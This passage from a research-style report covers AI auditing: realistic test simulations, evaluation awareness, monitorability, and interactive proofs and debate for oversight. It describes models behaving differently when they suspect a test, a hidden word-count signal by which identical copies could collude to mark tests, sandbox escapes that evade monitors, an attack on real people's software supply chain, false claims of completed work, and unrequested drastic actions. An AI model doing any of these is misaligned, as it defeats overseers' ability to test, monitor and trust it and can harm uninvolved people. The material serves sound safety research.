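4. A copy of the target compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more real.

In the main experiment, four drafts each went through two rounds of criticism and revision, and the four winners then met in a knockout.

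The second technique, DISH, runs the target in the same software developers use it with, such as the coding tool Claude Code. The auditor intercepts the traffic and controls what the target sees, but the system prompt and tool descriptions match those of a real deployment.

A copy of the target reads a test transcript and a real one and ranks them by how real they look. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the test looks more real, so a perfect simulation would win 50%. If the win rate is w, the target is right in 1 − w of comparisons, and its advantage is 1 − 2w. The table shows the effect of critique refinement alone.

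| Target | Win rate before | Win rate after | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Even the smallest advantage in the table is about 48 times the 0.01 that counted as a flaw in Dual EC's output.

More capable targets were harder to fool. In a variant of the experiment with 11 rounds of refinement, the win rate rose from 3% to 11% on Opus 4.7, from 12% to 35% on Sonnet 4.6, and from 66% to 83% on the small model Haiku 4.5. Even before the refinement, Haiku usually judged the simulations more realistic than real use. The simulations were still distinguishable, because reversing Haiku's answers after the refinement would give the right answer 83% of the time, but Haiku itself would presumably behave as if most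 of the tests were real.

DISH raised the win rate in coding tests from 9% to 21% on Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% on GPT-5.5. Adding critique refinement raised the GPT-5.5 rate to 9%. For the other three targets, the gains from DISH alone were not statistically significant.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the tasks, since a chance to sabotage a competitor is unusual in real work. To isolate the effect of the surroundings, Ahlqvist and colleagues started simulations from the first messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared each one with the original session. Neither technique alone reached a win rate of 20% on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, so even with an ordinary task, these targets could still tell the simulation from the original with an advantage above 0.6.

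### What realism costs

A conversation becomes more realistic if nothing suspicious happens in it, so making an audit more realistic can lead it away from its purpose. Ahlqvist and colleagues had other models rate how closely each audit kept to its instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1. With critique refinement, the rating fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on GPT-5.5, and by less on the other targets. As a critic, GPT-5.5 mentioned the purpose of the test in about 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 was the critic instead, the audits of GPT-5.5 kept to their purpose again. Realism also improved among the audits that had not drifted, so drift does not fully explain the gains.

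The more realistic audits found different problems. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse when the simulated user announced a harmful plan, but often went along with the same harm when it was part of routine work, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have done things it had not done. GPT-5.5's problem had mostly been drastic actions that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and these became rarer once the simulation included a superior it could contact. Overall, ratings of bad behaviour rose for three targets and fell for GPT-5.5.

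An auditor could spend the same computing budget on longer audits. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested this by letting the auditor take 235 turns and try several lines of attack. The worst behaviour it found was worse than under critique refinement, but its most realistic attempt on Sonnet 4.6 had a win rate of 18%, against 28% for critique refinement on the same instructions. Ahlqvist and colleagues recommend the longer audits for finding as much bad behaviour as possible in current models, which in their view rarely seem to game tests, and the more realistic audits if the auditor suspects gaming.

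### If the target's feedback is dishonest

Critique refinement resembles the construction of risk predictors that pass an audit, but a model that gives feedback on its own test could hold back a successful attack in one round and use it later. The tests used to construct the predictors can't do this because each is a fixed program.

The target could mark tests through a small detail such as word count. Suppose every copy of the target prefers whichever version of an action has an even number of words. The main experiment produced 12 versions of each action, so at least one would nearly always have an even word count, and such a version would win the knockout. The target would then have about a 99% chance of seeing 30 actions in a row with even word counts over 30 turns. In real use, if odd and even were equally likely, this would happen about once in a billion conversations. The target could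 therefore be almost certain that it was in a test, although every message would look natural to a human reader. The copies would not have to communicate, because identical models can arrive at the same rule independently.

The realism score would not reveal the trick, because copies of the target also produce that score and could report a win rate of 50%. Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge that their method could let the target collude with its critics. They did not explore this, because they expect such collusion can be discovered in current and near-future models, and they saw no sign of it in the models' reasoning.

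A critic from another developer would make collusion harder, but the auditor would then be relying on a different model's judgment of what looks real. The auditor could also have a third model reword each winning action. This would erase the word-count signal, but a signal in the content might survive. Fresh randomness from users could defeat the back door in Dual EC in much the same way as rewording erases the word-count signal.

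The auditor also has no independent standard to check the feedback against. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* explains that validating any measure of evaluation awareness requires data on how the model behaves in deployment, which is what the test was meant to predict. So a low advantage on these measures is reassuring only if the auditor has some other reason to believe the model's answers. A high advantage is bad news either way, because a model cannot fake the ability to tell tests from real use.

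### Recognising a test without mentioning it

In Petri's original simulations, GPT-5.5 almost never mentioned that it might be in a test, but when asked to pick out the simulated transcript, it was right 99% of the time. An auditor who searched its reasoning for such remarks would have concluded that the simulations were convincing.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap in six open-weight models without asking them anything. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference in the model's internal activity between the two gives a direction, and projecting the activity for a new prompt onto that direction gives a score. At the best layer of each model, the score separated real chats from questions in a test of honesty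 with an AUROC above 0.7, or an advantage above 0.4. The chats and test questions also differ in subject and style, which may explain some of the separation.

In each of the same models, at least 93.9% of answers contained no sign of evaluation awareness, and the internal score barely predicted which answers would. The score is still connected to what the models wrote, because pushing a model's activity towards the "evaluator" side made it mention tests more often. Two models already had the internal distinction before their developers trained them to follow instructions, so it does not depend on rewarding a model for spotting tests.

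Newer models mention tests much more often. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's latest findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

The 96% figure alone does not show that Mythos 5.2 can tell tests from real use, because a model that also raised the question in 96% of real conversations would have an advantage of zero on this measure. Calculating the advantage also requires the false alarm rate.

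A model can also do harm by mistaking real people or systems for part of a test. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly.

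Tests remain informative as long as a model cannot tell them from real use, even if it also suspects a test during real use. Ivanov, who develops realistic tests, therefore considers such suspicion acceptable. But a model that thinks real people may be simulated could treat them worse. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believed that nothing was real.

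### Reasoning that monitors cannot read

Auditors learn what a model suspects mainly from its written reasoning, and that source is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The monitor is often another leading model, which reviews both the agent's actions and the text the agent uses to plan them (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

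One set of experiments used mathematics problems to measure how much a model can work out without writing anything down. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond problems of about 6 minutes. Guessing whether a conversation is a test probably takes much less thought, so written reasoning that doesn't mention a test is now weak evidence that a model suspects nothing. Recent models were also better than older ones at leaving certain content out of their reasoning when told to, though they rarely kept it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI, which ran these tests, has no figures on how often models do this without being told to.

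In another experiment, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. The model is again the generator, and the distinguisher is a monitor that sees only the model's actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models and 32% for an unnamed newer model. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, which the 45% excludes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps, and AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

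### Acting on the suspicion

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in real use. Researchers check this by changing what the model believes about its situation and seeing whether its behaviour changes. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a summary of a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. In such cases, an ordinary test makes the model look safer than it is.

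A small experiment suggests that this effect may be growing. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers a single change to the prompt, and peralice calls it "very tentative". Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws, so its good behaviour on obvious temptations may not extend to less obvious ones.

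Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a difference in the opposite direction. They studied how six models respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it the objective did, and correct and incorrect objectives had opposite effects. The line that peralice added revealed the objective as well as the test, which may be why it worked so well on Fable 5.2.

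This makes the direction of the error hard for an auditor to predict. A model that thinks it is being tested on problem-solving may ignore a warning that it would heed in real use, while one that thinks it is being tested on obedience may heed a warning that it would otherwise ignore. Auditors therefore can't safely make the usual assumption that a model which recognises tests will look better than it is, and a correction based on that assumption could make the estimate worse.

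Developers have started to look for the effect inside their models. According to the account of the Mythos 5.2 system card in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools examined the transcripts of Anthropic's automated audit. A judge concluded that in 43% of them the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that the card contains almost nothing about how the choices changed. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether the results from those 43% of transcripts are too favourable, too harsh, or wrong in ways that hardly matter.

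### Is a fake world harder to build than to detect?

The results so far concern particular simulations and models. *Open Problems*, an undated web page of research questions about the limits of evaluation, asks whether the auditor's difficulty is general. Its proposed "entanglement conjecture" is that building a consistent test environment is harder than detecting that it is fake, and that the gap widens as tasks become more complex. The builder has to make dates agree with news, markets and software versions, while a model needs to find only one contradiction.

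For example, an environment with 200 facts has 19,900 pairs of facts. If each pair has an independent one in 10,000 chance of conflicting, the environment contains about two contradictions on average and has none only 14% of the time. With 2,000 facts, the average would be about 200. But a model that checked 100 random pairs in either environment would have only about a 1% chance of finding a contradiction, so the conjecture also depends on models knowing where to look. Real environments contain mistakes too, so a contradiction exposes a simulation only if it is a kind that rarely occurs in real environments.

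On standard cryptographic assumptions, faking is not always harder than detection, because a pseudorandom generator takes little compute to run but its output cannot feasibly be distinguished from random coin tosses. This may not carry over to a simulated office, which has to fit a world that the model knows a lot about, whereas coin tosses do not have to agree with anything outside themselves.

The conjecture has no precise form yet. A formal version would need to measure how strongly a task is tied to its surroundings and specify what indistinguishable means, for instance whether the model may ask one question or a series, each depending on the last answer. For the measure, the page considers the mutual information between the solution and the environment, roughly how much one reveals about the other, but finds such definitions either too loose or too dependent on one formalism. Even with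 a formal version, a proof might fail. In the planted clique problem, someone hides a group of mutually linked points in a random network, and whether an efficient algorithm seems able to find the group depends on its size. Nobody knows whether realistic environments are like the easy cases or the hard ones.

The page describes an experiment, not yet built, that could provide evidence sooner. A model would browse the web through a filter designed to convince it that the date is a week later than it really is. At the easiest level the filter has to fake one software project's page, and at the hardest the whole internet, including news, markets and blockchains. The model may be doing another task, be asked afterwards whether the web was real, or actively look for contradictions. If the conjecture is right, the difficulty should rise steeply between faking a few websites and faking a company's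 internal systems. If a convincing fake of the whole internet proved easy to make, that would be strong evidence against the conjecture.

The auditor may also be able to avoid building a simulated world. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations from a recent deployment, remove identifying details, keep the beginning unchanged and let a new model continue. Everything the new model reads up to that point is consistent because it is real, and preparing it takes almost no work. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that models suspect a test about as often in these replays as in real traffic. A related method, LURE, replays a real session of agent work and adds a test question at the end. Ivanov, one of its developers, says the tests were indistinguishable from production data.

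These methods are the best evidence against the conjecture, but they work only for a limited class of tests. Once the new model does something the old one did not, the recording no longer shows what happens next, and somebody has to simulate it. It is therefore much easier to use a replay to test the next reply than to test a week of independent work, where the conjecture is most plausible. Recordings also contain few opportunities for the rare and serious misbehaviour that auditors worry about most, and auditors who add such an opportunity by hand again have to make it look real.

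A model may also recognize a recorded conversation as a test because another model wrote the earlier replies. Li and colleagues tested whether a judge would stop noticing this after rewriting the end of the conversation. After the judge replaced up to nine messages, the identity of the original model still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in scores. They recommend using real conversations with models from the same family as the model under test.

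Providers have conversations from real use, but outside auditors usually don't. OpenAI examined whether public data could take their place, using about 100,000 conversations from the WildChat dataset. Five of its recent models each wrote a new final reply to each conversation, and another model graded the replies for 19 kinds of bad behaviour. Because people now use AI differently from when those conversations took place, OpenAI compared the rates with its estimates from current traffic. An outside auditor could repeat every step except that comparison.

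## Weak verifiers checking strong provers

A simulated test works only if the model fails to recognise it, so the auditor's task gets harder as models improve. In an interactive proof, the stronger party's ability can instead help the weaker one. A weak verifier sets a puzzle that a strong prover can reliably solve only if the prover's claim is true. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced these proofs in 1985, with two requirements. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, except with a small probability.

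### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by links. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by sending the relabelling. To show that no relabelling works is harder, because a graph with 100 points has about 10¹⁵⁸ of them. The following protocol does it without trying any:

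1. The verifier tosses a coin in private to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It relabels the points of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover answers which graph it came from.
4. The verifier rejects the claim if the answer is wrong. Otherwise it starts again with a new coin toss and a new relabelling, for 20 rounds in all.

Suppose one graph is a ring of six points and the other is two separate triangles. Both have six points and six links, and every point has two links. The prover only has to check whether the graph it receives is in one piece, so it answers correctly every time.

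Now suppose the prover is lying and both graphs are rings of six points with different labels. Six labelled points can form 60 different rings, and a random relabelling of either graph is equally likely to produce any of them. The graph the prover receives therefore contains no information about the coin. The prover has a 50% chance of guessing right in each round and a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of guessing right in all 20.

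This is the guessing game from cryptography, with the prover as the distinguisher and the weak verifier as the generator who holds the secret. If the graphs are isomorphic, the statistical distance between the two sources is zero, so even unlimited computing power gives the prover no advantage. Unlike most encryption, this protection doesn't depend on a hardness assumption, so no new algorithm can break it. The verifier only relabels points and compares each answer with its coin flip, so it doesn't need to be able to tell the graphs apart itself.

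The coin has to stay secret in this protocol, since a prover who saw it could always give the right answer. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that whatever a verifier can check with secret coin tosses, it can also check through another protocol with public ones. The prover still sees each toss only after sending the messages that come before it.

### Checking a sum too long to add up

Around 1990, work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, and then by Adi Shamir, led to the theorem IP = PSPACE. It means that, with this kind of proof, a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponential time.

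Their main tool is a way to check a sum with too many terms to add up. Take f(x, y) = x + xy + 2y, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 2, 1 and 4, so the sum is 7. Suppose the prover claims the sum is 8. The verifier asks for the formula in x that results from summing over y. The true formula is 3x + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 7. The prover has to send a false formula whose values add up to 8, such as 4x + 2.

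The verifier then picks a random number for x, such as 10, where the true formula gives 32 and the false one gives 42. The prover now has to defend another false claim about a shorter sum, that f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) is 42. The verifier asks for a formula in y, picks a random number for y and then calculates f at the two chosen numbers without the prover's help. The false claim goes undetected only if the true and false formulas agree at one of the random numbers. The formulas are straight lines, and two different straight lines agree at one point at most.

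With 100 variables, the sum has about 10³⁰ terms, but the verifier still evaluates f only once. If no variable in f is raised above the third power and both parties compute modulo a prime near 2⁶¹, the verifier accepts a false sum with probability at most about one in eight quadrillion. The lower bound for query access to risk predictors relied on a similar idea, since its tests checked answers to hard questions against answers to easier ones.

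The theorem has two drawbacks for auditing. An honest prover may need an enormous amount of computation, and the verifier needs an exact formula for what it is checking.

### Verifying a learned model

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, consider a client who pays a company to train a model. They ask for a proof that the model's error rate is close to the lowest that any model in a given class can achieve. A proof that the company ran its training program correctly would not show that the model is good, because the company may have trained it on poor data.

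The client can measure the model's error rate on a random sample but may not know what to compare it with. An error rate of 15% could be excellent or very poor, so the company has to prove that no model in the class does much better.

Suppose the models are income cutoffs for loans, and the company claims that every cutoff is wrong about at least 10% of applicants. As evidence, it points to two groups, each making up 10% of applicants: people who earn less than $40,000 and repaid, and people who earn more than $45,000 and defaulted. A cutoff below $40,000 approves everyone in the second group, and any higher cutoff rejects everyone in the first, so every cutoff is wrong about at least one whole group. The client only has to check the sizes of the groups, which takes a modest sample.

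For models that combine d such cutoffs, the company sends d pairs of groups. The client can check them all with about √d samples, while learning a good model takes a number of samples proportional to d. If d is 10,000, checking takes roughly 100 samples and learning takes roughly 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The model the client accepts may have up to twice the lowest possible error rate, plus a small margin.

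In another protocol, the client needs answers to questions it chooses but has only random examples. It sends the company its questions mixed with some whose answers it already knows, like the canaries in black-box audits. Both protocols are sound against a company with unlimited computing power. But Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a class of models for which verification takes as many samples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor, so a prover does not always help.

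Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, further reduced the number of examples the verifier needs. For rules that depend on only k features, the number of random examples grows with 2ᵏ and does not depend on how many features a file contains. They also proved that if the honest prover has unlimited computation, a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class of yes-or-no rules. The limit on verification in that setting is how much computation an honest developer can do.

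A verifier can also use fewer samples by ignoring differences that don't matter. Testing whether a source of 100-bit strings is perfectly uniform takes on the order of 2⁵⁰ samples, or about 10¹⁵. In *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) count only differences that some distinguisher in a limited class would detect. The number of samples needed then depends on how complex the class is, and polynomially many are enough for all distinguishers of a given polynomial size. The test may still take a lot of computation. The paper also shows that such tests yield protocols for verifying learned models, and that the converse holds in a more limited form.

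### Letting the owner do most of the work

Audits of a finished model often estimate a rate, such as the share of harmful answers. Running the model and having people judge its output may be the expensive part. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) gives a method for moving most of this work to the model's owner without requiring the auditor to trust the owner's results.

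In the simplest version, the auditor chooses the cases, the owner reports a result for each, and the auditor repeats a small random sample of the evaluations. Suppose the owner claims a harmful rate of 3%, and the auditor wants to reject the claim if the true rate is 5% or more, a gap g of 0.02. The number of cases the owner evaluates is proportional to 1/g², and 1/g² is 2,500 here. To make a 5% rate look like 3%, the owner has to misreport about 2% of the cases. If the auditor repeats 150 evaluations, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false report. The auditor's work is proportional to 1/g, so halving the gap doubles the auditor's evaluations but quadruples the owner's.

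This guarantee holds regardless of the owner's computing power, provided the owner cannot change the model after learning the cases. A cryptographic commitment can enforce that condition.

The auditor needs fewer evaluations, but Couteau and colleagues prove that it generally still has to collect about 1/g² cases if they must come from real use. If a public program generates the cases, a lottery draw held after the owner fixes the model can select them. The owner then evaluates the model once, and any number of auditors can check the results with little computation. This certifies the rate only for generated cases, which may differ from real ones.

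The owner and the auditor may also disagree about what is harmful, which limits what the auditor can certify. The protocol that allows for this requires the gap to be more than twice the average disagreement. If they label 3% of outputs differently, the auditor can certify only gaps above 6 percentage points, so it could not certify a claim that fewer than one in a million answers are harmful.

### Machine-checked proofs

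OpenAI's Lean proofs of 2026, such as its refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, are a practical example of a small checker verifying the work of a much stronger prover. Such a proof is a single message, with no coin tosses and no secrets. It divides the argument into steps that a small program, Lean's kernel, can check against fixed rules of logic. The check requires no insight into the mathematics and no trust in the author. A more capable model can find proofs that nobody else could, but a correct kernel will still reject any invalid step.

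The kernel does not check whether the formal statement is the intended one. For the exponential time hypothesis, a reader has to confirm that the definitions of 3-SAT and running time are the usual ones. Small conventions can change a theorem. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, and Lean's main library defines division by 0 as 0. A statement may be trivially true because of an overlooked convention or because its assumptions contradict each other.

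The same difficulty arises when someone proves that a program is correct. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A prover rewarded for every accepted proof has a reason to look for such omissions, so it should not write the specification alone.

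People therefore still have to read the statement, its definitions and the axioms that the proof uses, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. For a famous conjecture, many experts also know what the statement should look like. An auditor who writes a specification for a new system has no long history of use to rely on and few other readers to catch a mistake.

### Two provers who disagree

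Most claims about an AI system's work have no formal proof, but a second strong party with the opposite interest can help a weak judge. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) studies a learner who must choose the better of two models with help from two provers, at least one of them honest. Both provers report the models' answers and the true answers for a set of cases. If the provers disagree about a value, the learner checks it directly and from then on believes the prover who was right, so one check is enough for any number of cases.

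The two provers can even guide the learner to the rare inputs on which the models differ, which random sampling might never find. In the most precise version of the task, a learner with only one prover would have to look up the truth for almost every input. The drawback is again the honest prover's work, which can be exponential if the prover knows nothing about the models in advance.

Debate applies this idea to arguments in ordinary language. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program while a second AI looks for faults. The second AI claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first traces the calculation, the second objects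 to one call to a software library, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed, which a person can check without understanding the rest of the code.

If each round halves the part in dispute, 20 rounds reduce an argument of a million steps to a single step. This works if the critic can tell which half contains the error. The original theory assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so the critic always could.

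### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, which a dishonest one can exploit. Suppose a large number is the product of two secret primes, and a debater claims that it is prime. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the claim is false without revealing a factor. The dishonest debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten subclaims is false, but the honest debater can't find it without learning something about the secret factor, which cryptographers assume is infeasible. A random guess picks the right range one time in ten, and the dishonest debater can then divide that range again.

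In an obfuscated argument like this one, both sides know there is a flaw but neither can find it. Barnes described the problem in 2020, after such arguments had come up in debate experiments without anyone designing them. According to UK AISI's alignment agenda, a dishonest prover can produce an obfuscated argument in polynomial time that an honest one would need exponential time to refute. The flaw stays hidden because of a hardness assumption that would normally protect a secret key. The graph protocol avoids this problem because the verifier chooses the questions and knows the right answers.

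Doubly-efficient debate, an earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, avoids obfuscation by requiring the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater can then win with a feasible amount of computation, and the judge still checks very little. But the programmer in the example would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, including the parts nobody disputes.

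The newer protocol keeps the step-by-step narrowing but changes what the critic has to do. The critic becomes an estimator, who gives probabilities and does not have to locate the error:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover bets that this probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
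3. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw from these settles the bet.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat with the estimator's probability for it.
5. At the lowest level, a human judgment settles the last bet.

In the example with ten ranges, the estimator can state that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each subclaim a 90% probability of being true. If one subclaim is false, the number is not prime. This matches the estimator's first answer, so the prover wins nothing on that bet. The prover can't profit from the next bet either, because it doesn't know which range contains the factor.

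Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator whose probabilities are outcome indistinguishable from the truth under any test the prover could run. The proof corrects the probabilities step by step, as does the construction of risk predictors that pass an audit. Indistinguishability could hide a wrong predictor from the auditor in that setting, but here it protects the honest estimator, which also lacks the true probabilities and only has to keep the prover from exploiting this.

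The estimator needs more computing power than the prover. The bound on its size contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists, because every correction requires the true answers, so training would have to find one another way. The result therefore lets a weak judge rely on a contest between two strong parties if the critic is the stronger one, but it does not let a weak critic defeat a strong prover.

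### Arguments that survive small errors

An honest prover is guaranteed to win only if its argument is stable. Suppose each subclaim is changed from its true value with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε, no matter how the changes are correlated.

If eight of 12 studies find that a drug works, overturning any two of those eight removes the majority. When the two are chosen at random, each of the eight has a 25% chance of being overturned and the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. If an argument instead has ten steps and needs all of them, an error placed in one step at random gives each step a 10% chance of being wrong and always defeats the conclusion, so ρ is 10.

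Stability matters because an estimator could otherwise spread a large error about the conclusion across ten errors about the steps, each too small for the prover to benefit from. It also affects how many debates training needs. With ten subclaims per level and five levels, picking subclaims at random would find a single flaw about once in 100,000 debates. With ρ = 4, training gets a useful signal after roughly 4⁵ (about 1,000) debates. But with ten subclaims, the bound on the estimator also contains a factor of a billion.

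If no stable argument is available, the protocol may reject a true claim, but an honest estimator can still win on average against a false one, so the protocol fails in the safer direction. The stability requirement may exclude much of mathematics, where a single wrong step can invalidate a proof, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims. An earlier version of their main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of them found and fixed the error.

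The guarantee also concerns average performance. UK AISI points out that learning theory usually treats the remaining errors as random, whereas a capable model might choose where they occur. If a model answers a million questions with an allowed error rate of 1%, it could place 10,000 wrong answers where they would do the most harm.

### Measurements across capability gaps

When a person or a trained network replaces the exact verifier, researchers have to measure by experiment how often that replacement is fooled. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), an early example, tests prover–verifier protocols on a toy version of the graph problem and on checking code with language models.

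In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight depends on the difference in capability between overseer and opponent. They had up to 14 language models play four games against each other in both roles. They took each model's general capability, as an Elo rating, from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. A player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games out of eleven. They then fitted lines relating a model's general rating to its skill in each role, and used these to predict how often an overseer would succeed against an opponent rated 400 points higher.

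| Game | What the overseer has to do | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group, together with other players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Recognise a hidden backdoor in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The predictions use the best number of intermediate steps, in which each model that passes goes on to oversee a somewhat stronger one. Debate's predicted success rate of 51.7% is much higher than the other games' rates, but a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, so debate's advantage, as defined in the guessing game, is only 0.034.

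These numbers are extrapolations, since the models' ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377 and no two were 400 points apart. The models date from early 2025 or before, and they tried to deceive because they were instructed to. The differences between the games may be more informative than the exact percentages. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no more successful at persuading judges. In Backdoor Code, general capability helped the attacker more than the overseer. More capable attackers produced working backdoors more often, but the ones that worked were no harder to detect.

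Later experiments have had mixed results. Many of debate's earlier successes came from tasks in which the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, so those successes partly reflected the debaters' greater access to evidence. The gains were smaller in mathematics, coding and logic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate also helps in domains with verifiable answers. It also notes that the usual comparison, in which a single adviser argues for an answer, can be unfair to the adviser because it may have to defend an answer it would not endorse.

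The best format may depend on how strong the judge is. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two models, this format did 6.3% better than debate for the weakest judges, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse for stronger ones. Results from a second pair of models don't show whether this pattern holds, because the judges hardly differed in ability.

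*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares human and weaker AI judges using the same debater. Debate led the humans to correct their judgments even though they lacked expertise in the subject, but it did not help the models do so. Engels and colleagues used only models as judges, so their low figure for debate may underestimate how well people could do. The figure would be more directly relevant to a developer who plans to use an older model to oversee a newer one.

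### What a verifier has to be able to ask

All the proofs in this section start from a precise claim, such as that two graphs differ or that an error rate is below 5%. "This model is safe" has no agreed formal statement, but an auditor can state parts of it precisely. For instance, the claim could be that people following certain instructions would label as harmful at most 1% of the model's answers to a certain distribution of requests. The proof then covers only those requests and instructions. UK AISI thinks full formal verification may be too hard and hopes to combine weaker guarantees with experiments.

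Honesty might be easier to define than safety, but it has no settled definition either. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems, tentatively defines a model as honest if no small program that can call the model does more than slightly better than chance at telling the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. An honest model could then be wrong, but only where it had no usable sign of its error. The definition also relies on indistinguishability, but here the auditor wants the distinguisher, the small program, to fail. Testing a model against this definition would require some questions whose answers the auditor already knows.

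The judge can also be wrong. If people consistently misjudge certain questions, a debater can steer the argument towards those questions. Repeating the debate with other judges will not help if they make the same mistake. UK AISI lists this as an open problem. Debaters might also cooperate to mislead the judge, but the proofs assume that one side is honest or that the two compete.

Interactive proofs of this kind also can't show that a model is unable to do something. In the graph protocol, a prover who answers 20 questions correctly has shown that it can tell the graphs apart, but one who answers at random may only be pretending that it can't, and a model could do the same. These proofs therefore do little to support arguments that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited. METR relied mainly on such an argument when it judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low.

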